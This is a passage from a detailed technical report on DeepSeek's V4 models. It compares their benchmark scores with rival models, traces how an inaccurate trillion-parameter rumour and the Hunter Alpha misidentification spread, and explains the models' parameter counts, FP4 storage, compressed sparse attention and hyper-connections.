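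"Unlike R1" was therefore wrong about reasoning. R1's training method shaped V4's specialists, and with thinking on, V4 works through a problem in writing before it answers, as R1 did. V4 is broader than R1, as the phrase implied. Users can turn its reasoning off, and DeepSeek trained it to use tools. It also handles small tasks for the chatbot that would normally require a separate small model, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search and giving the conversation a title. But V3.1 had already combined quick answers with reasoning eight months earlier. It would have been more accurate to describe V4 as the successor to both V3 and R1.

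### Knowledge and reasoning scores

DeepSeek compared V4-Pro in Think Max with three closed models from American companies and with open-weight models including Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All of them ran with reasoning on. The scores are again percentages.

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
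| SimpleQA-Verified | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 | 36.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 90.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 36.4 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 89.8 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Apex | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 24.0 |

V4-Pro improved most clearly at recalling facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, it beat every open model by about 20 points and two of the three closed models by more than 11, though Gemini was still far ahead. The improvement was already present before post-training: on the same questions, in a somewhat different set-up, V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2 per cent, compared with 28.3 for V3.2's and 30.1 for V4-Flash's. This fits the idea that larger models store more facts.

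V4-Pro scored close to the other open models on academic questions. DeepSeek writes that V4-Pro slightly outperformed Kimi on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but by DeepSeek's own figures Kimi was 0.4 points ahead on GPQA. When the models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, V4-Pro scored 48.2 per cent, the lowest of the six models DeepSeek compared, and Kimi scored 54.0 per cent.

In mathematics, the best models all score above 90 per cent on HMMT, so it no longer separates them. On Apex, which still does, V4-Pro scored more than 20 points below Gemini. DeepSeek also tested V4 on formal proofs, which a computer program checks line by line. The model first wrote solutions in ordinary language, discarded those that failed its own checks, and used the rest to guide the formal versions. With a large amount of computation, it scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard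 competition for university students, matching the best result known at the time.

A general-purpose model also has to be good at ordinary work, and DeepSeek built its own tests to measure this. On everyday writing tasks in Chinese, V4-Pro won 62.7 per cent of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1 per cent. On the most demanding writing prompts, it lost narrowly to Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than the one in the table. In a blind comparison by human graders on 30 Chinese office tasks, in fields such as finance and law, V4-Pro won or drew against Opus 4.6 63 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging, but 30 tasks is a small sample, and DeepSeek chose both the tasks and the language.

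In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek puts V4-Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier because it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The release dates roughly support this. Google had released Gemini 3.0 Pro about five months before V4, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 seven weeks before it, so V4-Pro was between seven weeks and five months behind on these tests.

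That calculation covers only reasoning tests and only models that the public could use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week as V4, and Anthropic was already testing its Mythos model with selected companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September with scores above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, wrote that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

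## About one trillion parameters

V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash has 284 billion. In the three months before the release, articles that gave a size for V4 usually put it at about one trillion, and few named a source. That figure was too low and probably began as a guess.

### The earliest appearance of the figure

The Information began the coverage of V4 on 9 January 2026 with a report whose opening mentions the model's coding results but not its size. TokenRing's *The DeepSeek Shock* (2026), published twelve days later, is the earliest traceable article with the trillion-parameter figure. It is a promotional text from a company that sells software for managing AI agents. TokenRing credited "technical disclosures and leaked benchmark data" but didn't name a source for either.

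The article contains enough detail to check against DeepSeek's technical report.

| Detail | TokenRing, January | V4-Pro, April |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | about 32 billion | 49 billion |
| Experts chosen for each token | 16 | 6, plus one shared expert |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Extra connections between layers (mHC) | yes | yes |
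| Attention to selected earlier text only (DSA) | yes | yes |
| Look-up memory for stored facts (Engram) | yes | not among the listed components |

DeepSeek had already published papers on mHC, DSA and Engram, so anyone could have written the last three rows by assuming V4 would use all of the company's recent research. The top three rows required knowledge of the model itself, and TokenRing got all of them wrong. It was right about the context window, so it may have had some real information, but nothing suggests it had any about the model's size.

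*DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance*, on the website of Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, is very similar to TokenRing's article and shares phrases with it, including "technical marvel of sparse architecture" and the "Top-16" experts. Introl's page has no date, but it mentions a paper of 13 January and gives mid-February as V4's expected release date, so the two texts are at most a few weeks apart. Introl also wrote, wrongly, that DeepSeek had released V4's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Silicon Wire and Noqta repeated that mistake in March along with the 32 billion active parameters, so Introl's page, or something copied from it, is a likely source for both.

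Introl's own numbers are inconsistent. One of its tables has "V4 full weights" running on four gaming graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, in a computer with another 256 gigabytes. A trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, more than the combined 352 gigabytes.

People guessing at V4's size could have borrowed figures from existing models. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, the same figures TokenRing gave for V4. In April, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) gave V4 between 32 billion active parameters, as in Kimi K2, and 37 billion, as in V3. An older rumour, from April 2025, gave 1.2 trillion parameters, 78 billion of them active, for a model people then called R2, which DeepSeek never released.

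No newsroom with its own sources on V4, including the Financial Times, is known to have confirmed the trillion-parameter figure. Reuters gave it on 18 March as the stated size of a different model, Hunter Alpha. In The Express Tribune's version of the story, Reuters added that Hunter Alpha's specifications resembled "expectations in local media" for V4, but didn't name the outlets. On 10 April, when the figure had been circulating for eleven weeks, Chuangzhiji also gave a trillion parameters, but it cited Liang Wenfeng's internal message only for the launch date.

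### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha appeared on Wednesday 11 March on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface. Developers sometimes test unreleased models there under invented names, so that the maker's reputation doesn't affect how people judge the answers. Hunter Alpha was free, and in exchange its maker logged every prompt and answer. By Sunday it had processed more than 160 billion tokens, many of them from programming tools and from OpenClaw, a popular framework for AI agents.

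The model's profile page, OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026), lists one trillion parameters and a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. When Reuters questioned the chatbot, it described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, with training data up to May 2025. When the reporters asked who had made it, it gave only its name, size and context window.

According to TechBriefly, the Chinese outlet Whale Lab suggested that Hunter Alpha and a second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, could be early versions of V4. Many developers thought the same about Hunter Alpha, mainly because of its size, context window, knowledge cutoff and style of reasoning, though each was weaker evidence than it seemed.

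The model's size could only be matched to a rumour about V4, because DeepSeek had published nothing to compare it with. Daniel Dewhurst, the engineer who analysed the model, told Reuters that its scale and memory fitted specifications that had circulated since early in the year. They did, but those specifications had no known source. With hindsight, the match counts against the theory that the model was a test version of V4, because a test version of V4-Pro would have had 1.6 trillion parameters, not about one trillion.

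The context window was large but not unusual. OpenRouter had earlier offered anonymous models with windows of 1.8 and 2 million tokens, and the ones with 1.8 million turned out to be versions of xAI's Grok.

DeepSeek's own chatbot also gave May 2025 as its cutoff, the date its training text ends. But language models are unreliable about their own cutoffs. They can repeat a date from their instructions or infer one from how much they seem to know. Even a correct date would prove little, because companies that gather text from the web at about the same time often stop in the same month.

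Dewhurst thought the reasoning style was the strongest evidence because style is "hard to disguise" and reflects how a developer trained the model. That is reasonable, but style identifies a training method, not necessarily a developer. DeepSeek had published R1's training method and weights, so other companies could copy the method or train on R1's answers. Engineers who change jobs also take their habits with them, which turned out to matter in this case.

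The four clues would have been more convincing if they had been independent. The model's size and context window both relied on the same unsourced specification, so together they were little more than one clue.

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. He pointed to differences from DeepSeek's existing models in "token-related behaviour" and architecture. Token behaviour is useful evidence because each family of models splits text with its own vocabulary, and a developer can't easily hide this from users. The same paragraph might come to 210 tokens in one family and 230 in another. The test wasn't conclusive in March, because a new model could have a new vocabulary. But according to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek kept V3's vocabulary and added only a few special tokens, so a real test version of V4 would have split ordinary text much as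 V3 did. Ozkul's architectural evidence was less reliable, because V4's architecture did differ from that of its predecessors.

OpenRouter's page also lists images among the inputs Hunter Alpha accepts. Readers of the Financial Times story could take this as another sign that Hunter Alpha was V4, although the newspaper had reported that V4 would generate pictures and Hunter Alpha answered only in text. The V4 preview does not accept images.

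Xiaomi, which makes smartphones and electric cars, identified the anonymous model as its own on 18 March, the day of Reuters' first story. Its AI team described the model as an "early internal test build" of MiMo-V2-Pro, which is meant for running AI agents, Reuters reported in a second story, published by The Standard. Luo Fuli, who leads the team, used to be a researcher at DeepSeek. She called the launch "a quiet ambush" and said of her team's speed that she had seen it "firsthand building DeepSeek R1". Her past at DeepSeek may be one reason the model's reasoning looked familiar.

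Past cases could have made people more cautious. In February an anonymous model named Pony Alpha had turned out to belong to the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenRouter's page now identifies the makers of five anonymous models besides Hunter Alpha, and none of the five came from DeepSeek. Two came from xAI, and one each from Mistral, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

After the episode, the trillion-parameter figure had no more support than it had in January. But for a week, anyone who believed Hunter Alpha was V4 could think V4's size was public, and articles about V4 kept citing a trillion parameters after Xiaomi's announcement.

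### The two models DeepSeek released

On 24 April DeepSeek announced that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and that V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches New AI Model as Funding Rumors Spread* (2026) described V4-Pro as the open-weight model with the most parameters. Willison reached the same conclusion, comparing V4-Pro with Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion, GLM-5.1 at 754 billion, and DeepSeek's own V3.2 at 685 billion.

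The official version that replaced the V4-Pro preview in August is about the same size. NVIDIA (2026) counts 1.65 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. V3's two published totals, 671 and 685 billion, differ because only the larger one includes an add-on module, and something similar may explain the extra 50 billion parameters over the preview.

Rumours of a smaller model were somewhat more accurate than the headline figure, because they implied that V4 would come in more than one size. TechBriefly reported that a "V4 Lite" appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March. The site remio put it at about 200 billion parameters, and hackermouse's *DeepSeek V4 Leak* gave it a second name, Sealion-Lite. Gizchina instead reported that it was on some of DeepSeek's API servers from early April. DeepSeek never announced a V4 Lite, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an early V4-Flash. If it was,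 remio's figure was about 30 per cent too low.

The next table compares V3, both V4 models and the rumour. Its last columns follow from the parameter counts and the download sizes.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Operations per token | Download | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 74 billion | 688 GB | 1.00 |
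| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 98 billion | 865 GB | 0.54 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 26 billion | 160 GB | 0.56 |
| V4 as rumoured | 1 trillion | 32–37 billion | 3.2–3.7% | 64–74 billion | – | – |

(V3's bytes per parameter use the count of 685 billion, which matches the contents of its files.)

### Where the parameters are

DeepSeek published enough of V4-Pro's design for a reader to recalculate its size. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert. An expert consists of three grids of numbers, each measuring 7,168 by 3,072. That gives:

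3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66 million parameters per expert

66 million × 385 experts × 61 layers ≈ 1.55 trillion parameters

Nearly all of V4-Pro is therefore experts. For any one token, the model uses six of the 384 plus the shared one:

66 million × 7 experts × 61 layers ≈ 28 billion parameters

The other 21 billion active parameters are outside the experts, mostly in attention, and are used for every token. The same calculation for V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and smaller experts, gives 278 billion parameters in the experts, of which 7.6 billion are active for each token.

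This also explains why the active share fell from 5.5 per cent in V3 to 3.1 per cent in V4-Pro. Each token passes through 9 of the 257 experts in a V3 layer, but 7 of 385 in a V4-Pro layer. V4-Flash uses 7 of 257, and its active share is between the other two.

### Calculation per token

Each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token, because the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 6*hd* operations for one expert, where *h* and *d* are the two dimensions of its grids. The expert has 3*hd* parameters, so this is two operations per parameter.

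V4-Pro therefore needs about 98 billion operations per token, roughly a third more than V3, although it has 2.4 times as many total parameters. A dense model of the same size would need 3.2 trillion. V4-Flash needs 26 billion, about a third of V3's amount. These figures exclude the operations for comparing each token with earlier ones, which increase with the length of the text.

With the rumoured 32 to 37 billion active parameters, V4 would have used as much compute per token as V3, or slightly less. V4-Pro has between 32 and 53 per cent more active parameters than rumoured. The rumours also underestimated the total parameter count by a similar proportion, so the rumoured active share was nearly right.

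Multiplying the active parameters by the number of training tokens gives a rough measure of how much computation training took. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. By this measure, V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3, and V4-Flash about three quarters as much.

V4-Flash's results suggest that parameter count is an unreliable measure of ability. Before post-training, it beat V3.2's base model on most of DeepSeek's tests with 42 per cent of the parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the base models of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro scored 87.8, 88.7 and 90.1 per cent respectively. DeepSeek attributes the gains to better data, design and training methods. Size made much more difference on FACTS Parametric, which tests what a model can recall without looking anything up. The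 same three models scored 27.1, 33.9 and 62.6 per cent respectively.

DeepSeek reports "notable instability" in training at this scale, with loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Restoring an earlier saved version of the model stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and found two remedies. One was to choose the experts for each batch of text with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed together. This slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was on, so DeepSeek's software switched it on only after a spike. The other remedy was to cap certain values inside the experts at 10. DeepSeek writes that it does not fully understand why either works.

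### Why the download is so small

V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, but its download is only about a quarter larger (865 gigabytes compared with 688). An estimate based only on file size, assuming V3's one byte per parameter, would have put V4-Pro at 865 billion parameters.

The difference comes from the number format. V3 stores most parameters in FP8, which uses one byte (eight bits) per number. V4's released models also use FP8 for most parameters outside the experts, but they use FP4, which has four bits per number, for the experts that the router chooses from. Four bits allow only 16 different codes, so the format divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and stores a scale factor for each block. If the scale factor is 1/64, the code for 3 stands for 3/64, or about 0.047. The same code can stand for a much larger or smaller number in a block with a different scale factor.

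Every 32 parameters share an eight-bit scale factor, which adds a quarter of a bit to each. At 4.25 bits each, V4-Pro's 1.55 trillion expert parameters take up about 824 gigabytes. The other 21 billion parameters add about 21 gigabytes at one byte each, for a total of 845. The 20 gigabytes still unaccounted for are probably the module that predicts more than one token ahead and some parts stored in more precise formats.

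Rounding a finished model's parameters this heavily can make its answers worse, so DeepSeek prepared V4 for it during post-training. The training software kept a precise 32-bit copy of each expert parameter, ran the model with the value rounded to four bits, and applied the correction to the 32-bit copy. The model learned to perform well with rounded parameters. The base models did not go through this step. Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which reproduces DeepSeek's table of downloads, lists the base models in FP8, so V4-Pro's base version should take up about 1.6 terabytes.

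For now, the format mostly saves memory. According to DeepSeek, current chips calculate no faster with this mixture of four-bit and eight-bit numbers than with eight-bit numbers alone, though future chips could be a third more efficient at it. The error in the rumour would also have had practical consequences for memory. A common server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. A trillion-parameter model in V4's format would fit, needing about 540 gigabytes, but to run V4-Pro a company would need a second server or newer chips. V4-Flash is small enough that Willison hoped to run it on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, after some further compression.

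### How far off the figure was

One trillion is 37.5 per cent below V4-Pro's size. It is the right order of magnitude, as almost any sensible guess would have been, because V3 had 671 billion parameters, competitors had already reached a trillion, and DeepSeek was unlikely to make its next flagship smaller. Proportionally, one trillion is slightly closer to V3's size than to V4-Pro's. It is also three and a half times V4-Flash's size, and the articles that described V4 as a single trillion-parameter model gave readers no reason to expect a second one.

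The figure seems more accurate as a description of a class of models. DeepSeek refers to "trillion-parameter" models when it discusses V4's training, and Chinese technology sites use a similar phrase for any model of about that size. A Chinese report that V4 was a "trillion-class" model would have been correct, and a translator could easily have turned that into "one trillion". This may excuse some of the later reports, but not TokenRing's, which gave one trillion as the total count alongside an equally specific and equally wrong number of active parameters.

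The figure of about one trillion parameters was probably wrong when it appeared. When TokenRing published its article on 21 January, sources were expecting the launch within weeks. Training on 33 trillion tokens takes months, and a developer has to settle the model's size before training starts, so DeepSeek had almost certainly fixed V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters by then. A late change of plan could explain the missed launch dates, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in size.

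Similar numbers have since circulated about DeepSeek's next models. In September The Information reported that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技. The site guessed that the smaller model was V4.1-Pro and filled in the rest of its specification with estimates from an AI model. It labelled them as estimates, but other sites can copy the numbers without the label. A week earlier 快科技 had passed on a tip that a "DeepSeek Code 2.0" with more than 3 trillion parameters was due that month, though it doubted the tip's reliability. DeepSeek's list of releases up to 13 November contains no such model.

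## A context window of one million tokens

Both V4 models have a context window of one million tokens, as the press had reported. By the spring this was easy to predict, because DeepSeek's chatbot had offered a window of that size since 11 February, ten weeks before the release.

### The reports and the February test

The Information reported in January that V4 had made breakthroughs in handling extremely long coding prompts. This was a claim about ability rather than window size, since a model with a large window can still handle a large program poorly. TokenRing's article later that month gave the figure of one million tokens, along with incorrect parameter counts.

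According to Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026), the context window of DeepSeek's web and mobile chatbot grew from 128,000 tokens to one million in the second week of February. AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service* reports that DeepSeek's official assistant told a group of developers that the website and app were testing a new model structure for long texts. The API still served V3.2, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens.

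The test model was probably an early V4. TrendForce reported that its knowledge cutoff had moved from July 2024 to May 2025, so DeepSeek had trained it on newer text rather than just raising a limit on the old model. Like the V4 preview, it also could not interpret images. The investor site Longport was less sure. Its article *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* reported the chatbot's reply that it was probably the last of the V3 series, not V4, but the chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence.

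On 18 March, Reuters wrote in a story carried by The Express Tribune that Hunter Alpha's million-token window resembled what "local media" expected of V4. By then, those media didn't need an inside source to expect this, because DeepSeek's app already had a window of that size. Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds AI agents, was struck in the same story that Hunter Alpha combined such a window with reasoning and free access, because "most frontier models with that context window come with real cost at scale". V4's design mainly addresses that cost.

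(Some readers met the claim in a slightly larger form. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, quotes DeepSeek as promising a context of "one million words". DeepSeek (2026) used the Chinese word 字 in its own summary of the release, which normally means a written character. In English, a million tokens is about 750,000 words.)

### Why long texts are expensive

In each layer of a language model, attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high total means a good match. The layer turns the totals into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. In "Anna gave Ben the keys because he was driving", the query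 for "he" should match the key for "Ben" well, so the average adds information about Ben to the model's representation of "he".

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 8.2 billion for 128,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. A text 7.8 times as long therefore needs 61 times as many comparisons, and the model repeats them in every layer.

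Memory is the other problem. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and generating each token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These don't change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recalculating them. The cache grows in proportion to the text, and every conversation needs its own.

For comparison, DeepSeek uses a common design with eight sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number:

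2 (key and value) × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes per token and layer

A model with 61 layers, the same number as V4-Pro, would need about 250 gigabytes of memory for a million tokens. A single user's document of that length would fill three H100 chips, before counting the model's parameters.

Agents make this worse. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* points out that an agent adds the result of every command or search to its context, and the model then has to process every later token against all of it. An agent that runs hundreds of commands can build up a context longer than most people would type or paste into a chatbot.

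### Compressed Sparse Attention

V3.2 already saved some of this work. For each token, a small component picked out the earlier tokens that seemed relevant, and the main attention calculation skipped the rest. But the component still had to score every earlier token, and the cache still held an entry for each.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes two new kinds of attention in V4. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) shortens the cache and then, like V3.2, selects which entries to attend to. It works in four steps.

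1. **Compression.** The layer merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. The new entry is a weighted average, and the layer calculates the weights from the text itself, separately for each of the 512 positions. One token can therefore dominate some of the numbers and its neighbour the others. Each entry draws on its own four tokens and also on the four before them. This overlap presumably helps with phrases that straddle a boundary.

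2. **Scoring.** A component with the name "lightning indexer" gives each compressed entry a score for its relevance to the current token. It uses separate, shorter keys of 128 numbers, stored at four bits each, which makes the comparison cheap.

3. **Selection.** The layer keeps only the entries with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.

4. **Attention.** The layer performs ordinary attention on the selected entries. Each entry serves as both key and value, which saves storing two lists, and all of the layer's query heads (parallel sets of queries, 128 in V4-Pro) share it.

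The score in the second step is:

I(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) · ReLU(q(t, h) · K(s))

Here *t* is the current token, *s* a compressed entry and K(*s*) its short key. The indexer has 64 heads, each with its own query q(*t*, *h*) and its own weight w(*t*, *h*). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there were only two heads, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and an entry matched the first at 5 and the second at −3. Its score would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. The bad match on the second head doesn't lower the score, which seems sensible for a search because a passage can be worth reading for a single reason.

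With compression alone, a token could not attend to the tokens just before it, which usually matter most. A model must not use information from later tokens when predicting the next one, so a token can attend only to compressed entries that were complete before it. DeepSeek therefore also lets every token attend to the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

If the indexer leaves an important entry out of its top 1,024, the token can't use it in that layer. DeepSeek reduced this risk by first training the models with full attention (for V4-Flash, over the first trillion tokens). It introduced selection only once the training texts had reached 64,000 tokens in length, after a short stage that trained the indexer.

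### Heavily Compressed Attention

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. The compressed text is so short that the layer needs no indexer and attends to all of it, plus the same window of 128 recent tokens.

CSA can read a few places closely, while HCA covers the whole text at low resolution, with roughly a paragraph compressed into each entry. Most layers alternate between the two. In V4-Pro, the first two of the 61 layers use HCA and the other 59 alternate. In V4-Flash, the first two of the 43 layers use only the window of recent tokens. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a CSA layer can use what an HCA layer has gathered from the entire text to select what to read.

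Hugging Face explains the mixture by saying that different layers need different patterns of attention, so using one mechanism everywhere would waste some of the model's capacity. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's next architecture didn't use HCA, so the mixture can't have been essential.

### The calculation at one million tokens

Suppose V4-Pro has read exactly one million tokens and is about to write the next one.

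A CSA layer compresses one million tokens into 1,000,000 / 4 = 250,000 entries. The indexer scores all of them and the layer keeps 1,024, which represent 4,096 tokens, or about 0.4 per cent of the text. Including the 128 recent tokens, the layer attends to 1,152 entries in total.

In an HCA layer, one million tokens make 7,812 full entries of 128 tokens each, with 64 tokens left over. The leftover tokens fall inside the window of the 128 most recent tokens, so the layer still attends to them. In total, it attends to 7,812 + 128 = 7,940 entries.

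| Per layer, at one million tokens | Ordinary attention | CSA | HCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range entries in the cache | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 7,812 |
| Entries the indexer scores | none | 250,000 | none |
| Entries in the main attention step | 1,000,000 | 1,152 | 7,940 |

Computation still increases with length, except in the last step of CSA, which stays the same size. At two million tokens, the indexer would score 500,000 entries and an HCA layer would attend to more than 15,000.

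Each cache entry holds 512 numbers. The 64 that carry information about position take two bytes each and the other 448 take one byte each, for a total of 576 bytes. A CSA entry needs another 64 bytes for its short key.

CSA: 250,000 × 640 bytes = 160 megabytes per layer

HCA: 7,812 × 576 bytes ≈ 4.5 megabytes per layer

About half of V4-Pro's layers use CSA, so the whole cache comes to roughly 5 gigabytes. This agrees with DeepSeek's statement that V4 needs about 2 per cent as much cache as the common design, which would need 250 gigabytes. Nearly all of the 5 gigabytes is for the CSA layers, because the HCA layers need very little cache.

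### Savings compared with V3.2

DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation V3.2 needs for each new token, and 10 per cent of the cache. It estimates 10 and 7 per cent for V4-Flash. V4-Flash's cache is about 70 per cent as large as V4-Pro's because the model has about 70 per cent as many layers and its cache entries are the same size. Having far fewer parameters doesn't make the cache any smaller.

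V4-Pro's active parameters alone require about 98 billion operations per token, compared with 74 billion for V3.2's, so the reduction in computation has to come from attention. If V4-Pro's total is 27 per cent of V3.2's, V3.2 would need at least 360 billion operations per token. At this length, V3.2 would therefore use about four fifths of its computation or more to search and compare earlier text.

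The percentages appear correct, judging from the design, but they apply to a length of text that V3.2's customers could never use, because V3.2 was limited to 128,000 tokens. The savings shrink as the text gets shorter, and for a brief question V4-Pro should need more computation than V3.2 because it has more active parameters. Customers who never send long documents gain little from CSA and HCA.

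DeepSeek also reuses caches between requests. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an agent's instructions or the earlier part of a conversation, and DeepSeek stores the compressed entries for that text on disk so that the model needn't process it again. Every layer also has an uncompressed window, and storing its entries for all tokens would take about eight times as much space as all the compressed entries together. DeepSeek can instead save the window entries only at intervals, or not at all. If it saves none, V4-Pro has to process the last 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens again to rebuild the window in every layer, which is less than 1% of a million-token context.

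### How well V4 finds things in a long text

DeepSeek trained V4 on texts that grew in stages from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million, the full length it advertises. It also collected more long documents, such as scientific papers and technical reports.

DeepSeek ran two tests with contexts of up to a million tokens. In MRCR, from OpenAI, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests and their answers, and the model must reproduce a particular answer, such as the third poem on some subject. This tests whether the model can find a passage and distinguish it from similar ones. CorpusQA questions require analysis across a large collection of documents, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use. The table gives the scores in per cent, with each model at the reasoning effort DeepSeek chose for the comparison.

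| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro beat Gemini on both tests but lost to Claude by more than nine points on each. DeepSeek measured all of these scores itself, including its competitors'. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's API failed to answer many of the requests, so V4-Pro ranked second among only three companies' models.

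V4 scores much higher on long-context tests when it reasons before answering. In Non-think mode, V4-Pro scored 44.7 per cent on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA, and V4-Flash scored 37.5 and 15.5. Think High raised V4-Pro's MRCR score to 83.3, and Think Max added almost nothing more. A user who gives V4 a huge document in Non-think mode will get much worse results than the headline scores suggest.

Retrieval also gets worse as the context gets longer. DeepSeek describes it as "highly stable" up to 128,000 tokens and acknowledges a visible decline beyond that. On the version of MRCR with eight similar passages, Hugging Face reports that V4-Pro in Think Max stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and falls to 0.59 at one million.

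This is hard to reconcile with the 83.5 per cent in the table, which DeepSeek labels "MRCR 1M". The most likely explanation is that 83.5 is an average over conversations of many lengths up to a million tokens, while 0.59 is the score for the longest ones. If so, V4-Pro gets about two fifths of this test wrong when its window is nearly full. The 0.59 score is more relevant to the press's claim, which was about the full million tokens.

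The models improved at shorter lengths too. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, V3.2's base model scored 40.2 per cent, V4-Flash's 44.7 and V4-Pro's 51.5. But in DeepSeek's trial of Chinese office tasks, V4-Pro was "less proficient" at condensing long material into short summaries, a common task that has little to do with finding the right passage.

When V4 reasons at length, the reasoning also takes up part of the window, leaving less than a million tokens for documents. Hugging Face gives 384,000 tokens as the minimum window for Think Max. In its own coding and search tests, DeepSeek limited the context to 512,000 tokens, about half of what the models accept.

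### Hyper-connections and Engram

Two of the components TokenRing predicted for V4 came from DeepSeek's published research: manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) and a memory module called Engram. DeepSeek used mHC in V4 and left Engram for a later model.

Hyper-connections change how information passes from one layer to the next. In an ordinary model, a single list of numbers per token runs through all the layers, and each layer adds its result to the list:

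new list = old list + the layer's output

This "residual connection" gives early information a direct path to the later layers. Hyper-connections replace the single list with several parallel ones, four in V4's case, and let the model learn how to mix them:

X(l+1) = B · X(l) + C · F(A · X(l))

X(*l*) stands for the four lists before layer *l*, and F for the layer's calculation. A combines the four lists into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the four, and B mixes the old lists with each other. The layer stays the same size, so the extra lists add little computation.

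The weak point is B. If the mixing enlarges the numbers by only 10 per cent in each layer, they grow more than 300-fold over 61 layers, and if it shrinks them by 10 per cent, almost nothing is left at the end. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers with unrestricted hyper-connections.

mHC restricts B to grids of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to one. (The "manifold" in the name is the set of all such grids.) Each new list is then a weighted average of the old ones. With two lists and the grid

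| | Old list 1 | Old list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New list 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| New list 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

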